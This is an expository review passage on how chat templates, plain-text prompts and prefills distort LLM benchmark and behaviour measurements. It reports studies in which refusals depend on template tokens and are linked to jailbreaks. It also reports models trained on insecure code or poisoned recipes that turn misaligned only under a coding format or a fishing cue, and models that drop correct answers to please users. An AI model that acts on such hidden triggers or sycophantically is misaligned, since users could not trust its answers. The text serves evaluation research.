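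### Answers that never come, or that nobody can read

A model can be marked wrong because it made a mathematical error or because it did something other than answer. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) uses the term "completion traps" for cases in which a base model treats an instruction as an unfinished document and adds to it. One prompt described Clara, a student with a part-time job and a heavy course load, and asked for a creative solution to her problem. The Llama-3.1-8B base model continued with another question about what Clara should do. The Gemma-3-12B base model wrote more of the exam paper: "There will be partial credit for good ideas that might just work". Both are reasonable continuations of a worksheet, but neither gives a solution.

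Small details of a prompt can make a base model look less capable than it is. Some of the coding prompts ended with the marks that close a block of code, and the base models often returned nothing. Cheng and colleagues think the models treated the marks as the end of the document. They deleted the marks before running the evaluation. Otherwise, the empty replies would have counted as an inability to program.

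When Cheng and colleagues sent chat models unfinished sentences as user messages, the models often commented on the scene, offered to elaborate or asked what the user wanted instead of completing them. This casts further doubt, at least for prompts inside a template, on Schreiber and Goldstein's assumption that chat models complete sentences as well as base models do.

Other replies attempt an answer that the scoring program cannot use. The original prompt in Westerhoff and colleagues' study told models to write the answer as a box containing the word "ANSWER", which they were meant to replace with their result. Qwen3-8B copied the word instead in 44 per cent of its replies. With the same prompt, Qwen3-32B began to reason in prose, and 98 per cent of its replies reached the 50-token limit without a box.

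In one of the study's comparisons, Westerhoff and colleagues kept the questions, template, user message and scoring program the same and varied only whether the reply began with a short prefill that led straight into the boxed answer. Without the prefill, Qwen3-8B scored 5.1 per cent in its native template, and 91 per cent of its replies had no box. With the prefill, every reply had a box and the score rose to 31.6 per cent. A researcher who ran only the first version would have reported that the chat template severely impairs this model's arithmetic.

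Base models continuing plain text sometimes fail to stop. Cheng and colleagues allowed 4,000 tokens per reply and counted the replies still unfinished at that limit. The share was 0.05 to 4.3 per cent for three base models on four tasks, and at most 0.12 per cent for the chat versions. Replies that stop late are probably a more common problem than replies that never stop. A model may answer the question, then generate another question and answer that too. A scoring program that takes the last boxed number may then grade the wrong answer. Westerhoff and colleagues avoided this by cutting each reply at its first complete box. On the original prompt, using the first box instead of the last changed scores by at most 0.2 points, but the 50-token limit left little room for a second question. The choice of box could matter much more with a longer limit.

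These faults can also make a new method look better than it is. Westerhoff and colleagues set out to reproduce a study that had trained a small program, called a router, to choose which layers to skip or repeat for each question. The study had reported higher scores on every model. In the reproduction, the router raised scores only on models for which the original prompt broke the answer format, and a single fixed arrangement of layers raised them more. With a prompt that fixed the format, neither raised the score on any of the models tested under the original setup, which shows that the router had been repairing the format of the answers.

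### Splitting a score into readable answers and correct ones

A simple calculation shows how much of a difference between two frames comes from unreadable replies. Let p be the share of replies in which the scoring program finds an answer, and let a be the share of those answers that are correct. The score S is then

S = p × a

For example, Westerhoff and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B on 10,000 questions. With plain text, 38.6 per cent of the replies had no boxed answer, so p, the share that had one, is 61.4 per cent. The score was 34.8 per cent, so a, the accuracy among replies with a boxed answer, is 34.8 / 61.4, or 56.7 per cent.

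| | Plain text | Chat with the example as separate turns |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with a boxed answer (p) | 61.4% | 99.8% |
| Correct among those (a) | 56.7% | 51.5% |
| Score (p × a) | 34.8% | 51.4% |

The chat version scored 16.6 points higher overall, although a smaller share of its readable answers was correct. To divide the difference between the two causes, multiply the change in each share by the average of the other:

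change in S = (change in p × average a) + (change in a × average p)

The first part is 38.4 points × 0.541, or about +20.8 points, and the second is −5.2 points × 0.806, or about −4.2 points. The template's whole advantage on this test came from producing more readable answers.

The plain-text score of 56.7 per cent and the chat score of 51.5 per cent describe different sets of questions, so the gap does not show that the model reasons better with plain text. The share of plain-text replies without a box rose from 8 per cent at the easiest level to 75 per cent at the hardest. The readable plain-text answers therefore came mainly from easy questions, while the chat score also covers nearly all the hard ones. It would be fairer to compare only the questions on which both frames gave a readable answer, or to raise the token limit until almost every reply contains one.

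A model can give more readable answers but score lower overall. One fixed arrangement of layers made Qwen3-32B box its answer almost immediately. On the hardest questions, with 50 tokens, this version boxed an answer in 84 per cent of its replies, but only 15 per cent of those answers were correct, giving an overall score of 12.6 per cent. The ordinary model, with 1,024 tokens, boxed an answer only 65 per cent of the time, but 57 per cent of those answers were correct, giving an overall score of 37.0 per cent. A prompt that forces a quick answer can likewise make replies easier to score while preventing the reasoning that the researcher wanted to measure.

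The scoring program can also cause errors. Hochlehnert and colleagues advise against exact text matching and recommend a program that recognises equivalent expressions, so that one half and 0.5 count as the same answer. Someone should also read a sample of the replies the program could not parse. Twenty are usually enough to tell whether the model was still working on the problem, continuing the document, or giving a good answer in the wrong place.

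### Evaluation software and hardware

Most researchers run benchmarks with an existing program. Choosing a program also means choosing a frame, because programs differ in their prompt templates, in the software that runs the model and in how they extract answers. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested two models on AIME 2024 with two such programs, lighteval and evalchemy, and kept the hardware and sampling settings the same. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B scored 26.6 per cent with both programs. S1.1-7B scored 22.2 per cent with one and 17.7 per cent with the other. They describe differences between programs as generally one or two points, but neither model's result falls in that range. With three runs on 30 questions, the 4.5-point gap could be chance.

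They also ran the same models on five computer clusters. On AIME 2024, the results varied by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another, even after averaging over several runs. Part of this variation is also chance. Single AIME runs typically have a standard deviation of about six points, so if each cluster's score is the average of ten runs, the highest and lowest of the five scores will usually be about four points apart. The 6-point difference is therefore unremarkable, and the 8-point one is somewhat harder to explain by chance.

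Hardware can change answers even with greedy decoding, which in principle always gives the same reply. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions. Westerhoff and colleagues explain that this order changes with the number of prompts the software processes together. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one ranks higher. The model then writes a different token, which affects the rest of the reply and can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. To limit the problem, Westerhoff and colleagues kept each series of runs on one type of graphics processor and stored the first result for every combination of question and layer arrangement. A difference of one or two questions between frames is therefore worth explaining only if it appears again in a repeat run.

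These differences add up when another team measures the same model. Liu and colleagues reported that a 7B model they had trained from Qwen2.5-Math scored 43.3 per cent on AIME 2024, or 13 of 30 questions, in one greedy run. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the same model at 28.0 per cent, averaged over ten runs with their own software and settings. A score copied from one paper is therefore a poor baseline for an experiment in another, although these two results do not show which change mattered most.

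Public leaderboards have to choose one prompting policy for everyone. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open models from 2023 to 2025, originally gave chat models the same plain-text prompts as base models. Its second version, released in June 2024, used the native template for chat models and presented solved examples as separate turns. This was fairer to chat models, but it made their scores from the two versions not comparable. On the second version, comparisons between base and chat models also mix the effects of frame and training.

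### Checking the rendered prompt

Many formatting faults cause no error message, and the model still writes fluent replies. Researchers can find these faults by printing the rendered prompt, as both text and token IDs, for at least one question in every condition before the main run. The printout must come from the last step before the model, because software can add or remove tokens after the researcher's own code has finished.

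| Fault | How it arises | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled start token | The template writes the token that opens a text, and the tokenizer (the program that converts text to token numbers) adds another. | The first two token numbers are the same. The replies may look normal, with slightly lower scores. |
| Missing assistant marker | The software renders the messages but leaves out the tokens that begin the assistant's reply. | The prompt ends with the close of the user's message. Replies start with the word "assistant" or add to what the user said. |
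| Stray space | The prompt ends in a space. Many tokenizers join a space to the word after it, so the model meets an unusual break. | The last token is a lone space. Replies begin oddly, or scores change on tests that compare the probabilities of answer letters. |
| Unrequested system prompt | The template or the evaluation code inserts one. | The prompt is longer than the researcher's messages, and the extra text appears when someone decodes the tokens. |
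| Template option with no effect | The model's files have no template, or the program ignores the option for this kind of task. | The prompts with the option on and off are identical. |
| Examples in the wrong form | The program puts all solved examples into one user message, or splits them when the researcher wanted one message. | The printout has too few or too many role markers. Replies explain the examples or fail to copy their format. |

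A silently added system prompt is most harmful when comparing models, because it may be added for only some of them. In the study that Westerhoff and colleagues reproduced, the evaluation code used three different frames in what looks like a single setting. It added a system message for Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen1.5-MoE, used a template without a system message for Qwen3-8B, and applied no template to Llama-3.2-3B.

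Researchers should check whether a template option works by comparing the prompts produced with it on and off, rather than the replies. Rounding differences can make replies diverge even when the prompts match, so different replies don't prove that the option did anything. If many models get identical scores with the option on and off, that strongly suggests it did nothing.

Even when a study's code is available, it can be unclear whether the published results were produced with a chat template. When Westerhoff and colleagues ran the three Qwen models with the template, as the original code does, every score was lower than the published one. Without the template, some of the scores for two of those models matched the published ones. The published runs may not have used the template, or the rebuilt set of test questions may differ from the original. Printing one rendered prompt in the original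 paper would have shown whether the template was used.

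## How the frame changes refusal, self-description and variety

In a mathematics test, a reply without an answer is easy to find and count. Studies of behaviour have no answer key, so if a frame changes how often a model refuses or what it writes about itself, the result can be mistaken for a fact about the model. The effects can be large. In one experiment on models with harmful training, asking for answers as Python code raised the share of misaligned answers from under 1 per cent to 25 per cent.

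### Refusal and the tokens before the reply

Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests. The chat template always puts the same few tokens between the request and the reply, including the markers that close the user's message and open the assistant's. At each token, the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which can draw on everything earlier in the prompt. The activations at these fixed tokens can therefore carry a summary of the request, and the model begins its reply from there.

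Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, proposed that chat models rely too heavily on that summary when deciding whether a request is safe, a problem they call template-anchored safety alignment. They found it in a range of chat models and, by analyzing the models' internal workings, connected it to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. They also reported that detaching the safety mechanism from the template tokens is a promising way to make models more robust.

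Some of a chat model's caution may depend on formatting that the user never sees. A refusal rate therefore describes a model used with a particular template. Researchers who measure refusals on plain text, or whose software drops the assistant marker without warning, cannot assume that the rate holds for the chat product. They also cannot use this finding to predict how much the rate will change in a given frame, because the finding concerns the mechanism behind refusals.

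Base models also refuse harmful requests, so the template is not the only source of refusals. Three base models from the Qwen, Gemma and LLaMA families refused about half of a set of harmful requests on average, compared with about nine in ten for their chat versions. The base models read these requests in a dialogue frame with role markers, so the tests don't show how often they would refuse without any sign of a conversation. Small changes to this frame also mattered. In the exact Gemma template, the Gemma base model mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense, so the researchers had to alter the labels slightly.

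Base models may have learned refusing from chat transcripts in their pre-training data. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the LLaMA base model also refused about half the requests, and its web data predates the release of ChatGPT. Its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version gave long moral explanations. In the Qwen and Gemma models, the same pattern of activations seems to drive refusal before and after chat training, which suggests that chat training strengthened a mechanism the base models already had. The evidence for a shared mechanism is weaker in LLaMA.

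A chat model run without its template may therefore keep the caution it learned in pre-training but lose some of the caution that chat training tied to the template. The balance probably differs between models, so researchers have to measure it for each one.

### What models write about themselves

Chat models often respond to personal questions with a disclaimer such as "I'm just a language model". *As a Language Model* tested how much this depends on the template, using eight pairs of base and chat models with 1 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. Base models received forty prompts as plain text, and chat models received the same prompts both as plain text and inside their native template. Each model answered every prompt ten times in each format, at temperature 0.8 and top-p 0.95, with a limit of 500 tokens. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each of the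 9,600 replies contained a disclaimer or a claim of experience, such as "I feel". The table shows the averages for the ten prompts that invited the models to describe themselves.

| | Base model, plain text | Chat model, plain text | Chat model, native template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a disclaimer | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Replies that claim experience | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |
| Strength of self-reference, from 0 to 2 | 0.72 | 1.27 | 1.90 |

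Chat training and the template both increased disclaimers. On plain text, the disclaimer rate was 24 points higher in chat models than in base models, and adding the template raised it by another 17 points. Claims of experience were most common in chat models on plain text, at nearly three times the rate in base models, but almost disappeared with the template. The template raised disclaimers and lowered claims of experience in all eight chat models. A chat model without the template therefore still behaves differently from a base model.

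When prompted through its chat template and asked what it feels like to be itself, Gemma 2 9B wrote that a large language model has no feelings. When prompted in plain text, it wrote of "a ceaseless river of data flowing through me". The second reply reads like a poem or the opening of a story, so a judge could count a fictional narrator's feelings as the model's own claim. The study checked the judge against one person's labels for 87 replies. The judge and the person agreed perfectly on disclaimers and closely on the strength of self-reference, but the study gives no agreement figure for claims of experience, which are harder to judge.

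The researcher then tried to reproduce the template's effect by changing activations directly in three of the chat models. For each model, he averaged the activations at a middle layer during disclaimers and subtracted the average for other text. The result is a direction, a list of numbers that software can add to the activations at every generated token to encourage disclaimers, or subtract to discourage them. The table gives the share of replies with a disclaimer.

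| Model | Plain text | Plain text, direction added | Native template | Template, direction added | Template, direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28% | 50% | 40% | 70% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 53% | 52% | 70% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52% | 75% | 75% | 90% | 65% |

Adding the direction on plain text brought every model's rate to at least its level inside the template. All nine changes in the table go the expected way, but the individual numbers may be imprecise. The rates in the last two columns are all multiples of 5%, as they would be with 20 replies per condition, which would give a standard error of about ten percentage points.

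The study also added random directions of the same size as a control. These had no meaningful effect on Llama and Gemma but lowered Qwen's disclaimer rate by 25 points. Subtracting the real direction from Qwen lowered the rate by only 10 points, which is poor evidence that the direction has a specific effect. The increases in Qwen's rate are more convincing because the random directions lowered it.

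The experiment shows that a single direction is enough to restore the disclaimers. It doesn't prove that the template works through the same mechanism, since different causes can produce the same output. The direction for claims of experience was also mostly distinct from the one for disclaimers, and suppressing disclaimers inside the template mostly did not bring those claims back. The template therefore does more than move the model along a single scale from denying experience to claiming it.

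These results matter because researchers use models' answers about themselves to investigate self-knowledge, and some use them in debates about whether models have experiences. *As a Language Model* takes no position on inner experience and warns against reading either kind of statement literally. A study of these eight models would have found almost no claims of experience if it had used only the template, but would have found them in about one reply in seven if it had used only plain text.

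Neither frame can be assumed to produce more honest self-descriptions. Chat training may have taught the disclaimers as a standard reply, while plain text may lead the model to write a character. The internal state a model reports on may also differ between frames, so both reports could be accurate. Counting statements can't distinguish between these possibilities. A better study would also ask about something the researcher can check, such as the model's own accuracy on a set of questions, and see in which frame its answers match the facts.

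### Variety as the template comes apart

Researchers who want varied stories or ideas often find that a chat model keeps returning to the same few. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, tested whether the template contributes to this. They gave five chat models nine tasks, including explanations, story completion and recommendations, at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. For six of the tasks, they drew ten replies to each of 512 prompts and used another model to turn each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Variety was the average distance between replies to the same prompt:

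distance between replies i and j = 1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)

Here eᵢ and eⱼ are the two lists, and their cosine is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction. For news, travel and book recommendations, Yun and colleagues drew 1,024 replies per task, had GPT-4o label the topic, place or title in each, and computed the entropy of the labels. Entropy is zero when every reply has the same label and rises as the labels spread more evenly. The table shows one task of each kind.

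| Model | Short stories, template | Short stories, bare instruction | Travel, template | Travel, bare instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.19 | 0.38 | 1.31 | 2.50 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0.39 | 0.56 | 3.87 | 3.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 | 0.37 | 1.02 | 3.37 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.21 | 0.47 | 2.51 | 2.89 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.26 | 0.37 | 1.65 | 3.23 |

The bare instruction gave more variety in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. The paper defines its entropy score as a share of the maximum, but the travel and book scores exceed 1, so they must be ordinary entropies. This affects how to interpret the size of the gaps, but not their direction.

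Yun and colleagues tested which part of the template restricted variety. They first replaced the special tokens with invented markers that the models had not learned, keeping the layout. They then used a plain dialogue frame, and finally the instruction alone. On three models and three tasks, replacing the special tokens increased variety only a little. The plain dialogue frame produced more variety than either version with markers, but much less than the bare instruction. Much of the restriction seems to come from signalling that a conversation is under way, even with just a couple of ordinary words.

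Qwen's native template and the version with invented markers both included a system prompt calling the model a helpful assistant, but the plain dialogue frame did not. Qwen's gain between the invented markers and the plain dialogue frame could therefore come from removing the system prompt, from the simpler markers, or both.

Asking for variety inside the template had mixed results. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a request to be creative raised the entropy of travel recommendations from 2.10 to 3.51, above the 3.13 measured with the bare instruction. The same request reduced the entropy of book recommendations from 2.15 to 0.95. In the story tasks, it closed only a small part of the gap. Higher temperatures also increased variety, but less so inside the template.

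A distance score can rise because a model writes ten good stories or because it goes off task in ten different ways. Yun and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3.2-3B on conversations in a chat template and another on the same instructions in plain text, which helps separate these possibilities. The table compares the chat-trained copy in both frames with the plain-trained copy on bare instructions. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions.

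| Training format and test format | Variety, short stories | Variety, factual questions | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template, then template | 0.36 | 0.50 | 39% | 31% |
| Template, then bare instruction | 0.47 | 0.67 | 24% | 16% |
| Plain text, then bare instruction | 0.40 | 0.72 | 44% | 31% |

Removing the chat-trained copy's template made its stories more varied but roughly halved its score for following instructions. Some of the extra variety may therefore come from replies that ignored part of the request. The plain-trained copy had no such loss, and its stories were only slightly more varied than those the chat-trained copy wrote with its template. This suggests that most of the gain in story variety came from a mismatch between training and testing. Mismatch cannot explain every gain, because the plain-trained copy was the most varied of the three setups on factual questions.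 Researchers should have someone check which replies do what the prompt asked, then compare variety among those.

### The model or its training text

*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* removed both the chat template and the topic from the prompt. The researchers gave sixteen chat and reasoning models short openings such as "Actually," and "Let's break this down." They collected 16,000 continuations of up to 4,096 tokens from each model, at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9, and used gpt-oss-120b to label the subjects. When given such openings inside a chat template, the models usually asked what the user wanted.

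Without a template, the model families differed in what they wrote. The gpt-oss models wrote about programming in 27.1 per cent of continuations and mathematics in 24.6 per cent. Llama models most often wrote literature, at 9.1 per cent. DeepSeek models produced religious text in 4.6 per cent of cases, more than any other family, and Qwen models often wrote multiple-choice exam questions. A simple classifier identified the right family from a single continuation 80.4 per cent of the time.

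The preferences could come from the pre-training text, later training, or the prompts, and there is some evidence for each. The researchers suspect that Qwen's exam questions reflect large amounts of exam material in its training data. One Llama continuation included links to real Facebook and Instagram accounts, which the model probably copied from text it had seen. The standard and reasoning versions of Qwen3-235B had very similar mixtures of subjects, although their later training differed. This suggests that what they share, including pre-training, matters more than the reasoning training.

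But the output is not simply a sample of pre-training text. More than a quarter of the repetitive samples from Qwen and gpt-oss contained phrases an assistant typically uses with a user, such as "let me know" and "feel free to". A sample from DeepSeek reproduced a data format that labels one speaker "human" and the other "gpt". The researchers note that the model may have memorised this format from training or invented it, and the sample alone is not enough to tell which.

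The openings also influenced the topics of the continuations. Conversational phrases, phrases that introduce step-by-step reasoning and bare punctuation most often led to mathematics and programming. Openings like "This article presents," led to more medicine and biology. A prompt without a topic can still suggest a kind of document, so its continuations are not a neutral sample of what is in the weights.

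Because the model's weights produced the text, the wider variety shows what documents the model can write and which ones it favours after particular openings. It doesn't show what the model is good at, as the researchers point out. The gpt-oss models wrote about law in fewer than 0.2 per cent of continuations, but they are not necessarily worse at answering legal questions. The share of continuations on each subject also doesn't predict what the assistant will discuss, because chat users rarely send half a sentence outside a template.

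Running the same openings on the base model behind each chat model would help identify where the chat model's preferences come from. Preferences that appear equally in both probably come from pre-training, while those that appear only in the chat model come from later training. The study did not include base models, so the differences it found between model families describe finished models.

### Misaligned answers in the format of the training data

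The format of a request can also determine whether a test detects emergent misalignment, which Schreiber and Goldstein tested for with unfinished sentences. Betley and colleagues, who discovered the effect in 2025, noted that models trained on insecure code were more misaligned in a coding context. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) measured this in more detail in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked eight questions unrelated to code, such as what the model would wish for, 100 times each at temperature 1.

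The model answered the same questions without a system prompt and with one that told it to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. The table gives the share of misaligned answers, averaged over three training runs.

| Model and share of insecure code | No system prompt | Answer as a Python string |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
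| GPT-4.1, 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

GPT-4o without the harmful training gave no misaligned answers in the Python format, so the format alone does not cause them. They required both the training and the format. The ordinary conversations in the mixture seem to have taught the model to behave well in conversation, while the insecure code still determined its behaviour on anything that looked like a coding task. Even when only 5 per cent of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave some misaligned answers in the Python format.

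Both versions of the test used a chat product's model in a chat format. A study can therefore use the native template and still miss a behaviour because it left out a system prompt or a format that some users request. Many people use chat models for code, so asking for a Python string is not unusual. The behaviour's rate across all users would depend on how many of them ask for something close to the training data.

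Further training on ordinary conversations nearly removed the effect. Dubiński and colleagues took GPT-4o models trained only on insecure code and trained them on another 10,000 helpful examples. The rate in the Python format fell to 0.41 per cent, about ten times the rate without the system prompt. At that rate, the effect could easily fail to appear in a test of a few hundred answers.

The cue can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20 per cent were fish dishes with poisonous ingredients and the rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers when someone mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the person mentioned a fishing trip instead. The same cue can also affect one model much more than a closely related one. After training on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, GPT-4.1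 gave 7.1 per cent misaligned answers when a question came with a similar classroom explanation, compared with 0.3 per cent for GPT-4o.

### Predicting the direction of a frame effect

In most of these cases, a trained behaviour becomes more frequent when the frame resembles the training examples that produced it. Models learn disclaimers and a narrow range of replies from chat training inside a template, and they show both more often when the template is present. Similarly, models trained on insecure code learn misaligned behaviour in coding tasks and show it more often when the prompt has a coding format. This pattern would also explain why Qwen2.5-Math did best on bare questions, if its pre-training did join questions to answers as plain text.

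Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, turned a similar idea into a measurement. They trained six chat models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in twelve combinations. Before the harmful training, they recorded each model's activations for the training prompts and for 822 test prompts that a malicious assistant could answer harmfully. The distance of a test prompt x from the training data was

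d(x) = 1 − cos(h(x), μ)

where h(x) is the model's activation vector for the prompt and μ is the average vector for the training prompts. After the training, GPT-5.4 scored each answer from 0 for harmless to 100 for clearly evil. Prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and score was −0.73, where −1 would mean a perfectly consistent decline. Before the training it was −0.07, so the pattern was not already present in the models.

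This probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to any one prompt. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the noise. They also report the layer with the best correlation for each model, although many other layers showed the same tendency.

They tested format more directly by rewriting training data in a different format while keeping its content. For example, a conversation with bad medical advice became a request to complete a function that returned the same advice. This cut the rate of misaligned answers to the usual conversational questions, which no longer resembled the training format, by an average of 52.5 per cent.

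However, distance explained almost none of the variation in scores when Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of a question. The average score for the answers varied by 50 to 75 points between versions, depending on the model, and its correlation with distance was between −0.12 and −0.06 in the three models they tested. Distance did similarly poorly with paraphrases. A new frame also changes the tokens around a question without changing its content, so it may be closer to adding random tokens than to changing the subject.

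Li and colleagues did better with a direction fitted to the trained model's scores on the 822 prompts. Its correlations with the changes ranged from 0.33 to 0.75. But researchers need answers from the model under study to fit this direction, so they cannot use it to predict a frame effect before running the model.

A researcher who knows the format in which a model learned a behaviour can therefore reasonably guess whether a new frame will raise or lower it. The researcher still has to measure the size of the change, which has to be large compared with the variation between random seeds and temperatures, since these also affect refusals. The guess is less reliable when the model learned the behaviour in different formats over several stages of training, as with refusal, and least reliable when no known examples taught it. The rule gives no reason to expect claims of experience to peak in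 chat models without a template. It also gives no clear prediction for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which a model could learn from ordinary human conversation as well as from chat training.

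## Separating the effect of the frame from the effect of training

Studies usually prompt a base model with plain text and a chat model through its template, so the comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of the frame. In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026), for example, base models completed a statement, while chat models answered a direct question, inside their template if they had one. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the word "experience" appeared in 15 per cent of a small Qwen3 base model's replies to introspective prompts and in 35 per cent of the chat model's. This comparison also mixes training with the template, as the paper acknowledges.

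### Four results instead of two

The remedy is to test both models in both frames, which gives four results.

| | Plain text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | BP | BT |
| Chat model | CP | CT |

The effects are simple differences:

training effect in plain text = CP − BP

training effect in the template = CT − BT

frame effect on the base model = BT − BP

frame effect on the chat model = CT − CP

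interaction = (CT − BT) − (CP − BP)

The interaction is the amount by which the training effect changes when the researcher adds the template. It also equals the frame effect on the chat model minus the frame effect on the base model. The usual comparison uses only two of the four results, and it breaks down as follows:

CT − BP = (CP − BP) + (CT − CP)

The difference between the base model in plain text and the chat model in its template is the training effect in plain text plus the frame effect on the chat model. The interaction is the amount by which the training effect differs between the two frames. If it is zero, one number describes the training effect, but if it is large, the researcher has to report a training effect for each frame. A large interaction can be a real result of training, because chat training teaches the model what the template's tokens mean, and some of what the model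 learned may affect its output only when those tokens are in the prompt.

The interaction is also the hardest of these quantities to measure precisely. If the four results are independent and each has a standard error of s, the standard error is about 1.4s for a training effect and 2s for the interaction. Using the same questions in all four conditions and taking the differences question by question usually reduces the error.

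### Lead and push in a study of sycophancy

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) applied this design to a model's tendency to drop a correct answer when someone suggests a wrong one. It tested 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from base models through intermediate training stages to finished chat models. Each version answered multiple-choice questions from four datasets, with and without an added sentence such as "I think the answer is B".

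In both frames the prompt ended with "Answer:", which was a prefill in the chat template. Yao and colleagues then read the model's probabilities for the answer letters at the next token. The shared ending avoids most of the unreadable replies that spoil other comparisons between frames. On one dataset, the Mistral base model still wrote no usable letter in 4.9 per cent of plain-text replies and 9.9 per cent of replies inside the template.

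The study's two main measures are the lead, which the paper calls the gap, and the push. If a is the model's own answer and x is the suggested one, then

lead = log p(a) − log p(x)

push = lead without the suggestion − lead with the suggestion

The lead and the push are both measured in logits, the raw scores from which the software calculates probabilities. With a lead of 3.5 logits, the model's own answer is about 33 times as probable as the suggested one. If the suggestion reduces the lead to 1.0, the push is 2.5 and the model keeps its answer. The model switches only if the push is at least as large as the original lead.

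To compare how strongly models favor their top answer, Yao and colleagues also measured its lead over the second most likely option. In one case, they compared a Llama-3.1 base model with 70 billion parameters to a chat model with 8 billion.

| | Plain text | Chat template | Frame effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B base model | 3.5 | 2.1 | −1.4 |
| 8B chat model | 5.0 | 5.9 | +0.9 |
| Chat minus base | 1.5 | 3.8 | Interaction: +2.3 |

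With each model in its usual format, the gap would be 5.9 − 3.5, or 2.4 logits, which is larger than the gap in plain text and smaller than the gap in the template. The template widens the gap because it makes the chat model firmer and the base model less firm.

The two models also differ in size, so the bottom row does not isolate the effect of training. Yao and colleagues found that larger base models were little firmer than smaller ones, with leads between 2 and 5 logits from 7 to 72 billion parameters. But that range is twice as wide as the 1.5-logit gap in plain text. The pair still illustrates the arithmetic and the paper's own point that a small chat model can be firmer than a much larger base model.

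For models of the same size, the paper gives the frame effects as ranges. The template raised the lead of the 7B Qwen2.5 chat model from roughly 7–10 logits to 11–12, and that of the 7B Mistral chat model from 5–8 to 14–16. It changed the leads of their base models by less than half a logit. The interaction is therefore at least five logits for Mistral, but for Qwen it could be from under one to more than five. In the other families, each finished chat model's lead differed by at most 1.4 logits between the two frames, so most of these models' extra firmness does not depend on the template.

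These differences affect any study that counts changed answers. Suppose a user's opinion shifts the logits by 10 against the model's answer in both frames. That would overturn an answer that Mistral's chat model favors by 6 logits in plain text, but not one that it favors by 15 in the template. The model would seem more sycophantic in plain text even though the opinion had the same influence in both frames.

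The size of an interaction also depends on whether it is measured in logits or probabilities. If the 70B and 8B models were choosing between two options, the template would lower the base model's probability for its preferred answer from 97.1 to 89.1 per cent and raise the chat model's from 99.3 to 99.7. The frame effect on the chat model is about two-thirds as large as the effect on the base model in logits, but about one-twentieth as large in probability. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results, and logits are the better choice for measuring how far a model moved when its answer was already almost certain.

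### What depends on the template

The study's findings about a single suggestion mostly hold with and without a chat template. No chat model stopped responding to suggestions when Yao and colleagues removed its template, and adding a template to a base model never changed a suggestion's effect by more than 1.3 logits. Base models already gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger who is usually wrong. Yao and colleagues checked ten such comparisons in five model families and four datasets, and the direction was the same for base and finished models in 196 of 200 cases.

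The template changed parts of the ranking. For three of the four base models, the order of the suggestions by how strongly they pushed the model stayed similar, with rank correlations above 0.78 between frames. For Qwen2.5, the correlations were only 0.55 to 0.62. The chat versions of Qwen2.5 and Mistral gave a professor more weight than the user, and the Mistral chat model discounted an unreliable source, but both results depended on the template.

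Even two ordinary labels could matter. When Yao and colleagues put the questions in a plain dialogue frame, the OLMo-2 base model reversed its preference for the user's claim over the professor's. That frame attributes the suggestion to a user instead of an unknown narrator.

In a second experiment, the user replied to the model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Finished chat models then dropped more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly, while base models mostly kept theirs. Yao and colleagues conclude that training makes models give in to objections, but they ran this experiment only in the chat template, so it measures the effect of training there (CT − BT) and not in plain text.

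The result is still good evidence of a difference inside the template. The conclusion would be stronger if the difference also appeared in a plain dialogue frame, since a base model might keep its answer by copying the letter already in the transcript. Bare text cannot be used for this comparison because it has no second turn. The OLMo-2 base model could not be included because it stopped answering with a letter after the objection.

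### Base models that beat their chat versions

In *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy*, Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024) had models answer questions using retrieved documents and found that base models usually did better than chat models. They tested the base models in plain text and most of the chat models with and without the chat template. This gives results for three of the four combinations of model and format, the same three as in *As a Language Model*.

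On one set of general-knowledge questions with five documents each, the Llama 2 base model scored 61.2 per cent. Its chat version scored 46.1 per cent in plain text and 18.1 per cent in its template. Of the 43-point drop, about 15 points came from training, measured in plain text, and about 28 from adding the template. Without a score for the base model in the template, we cannot calculate the effect of training there or the interaction between training and the template.

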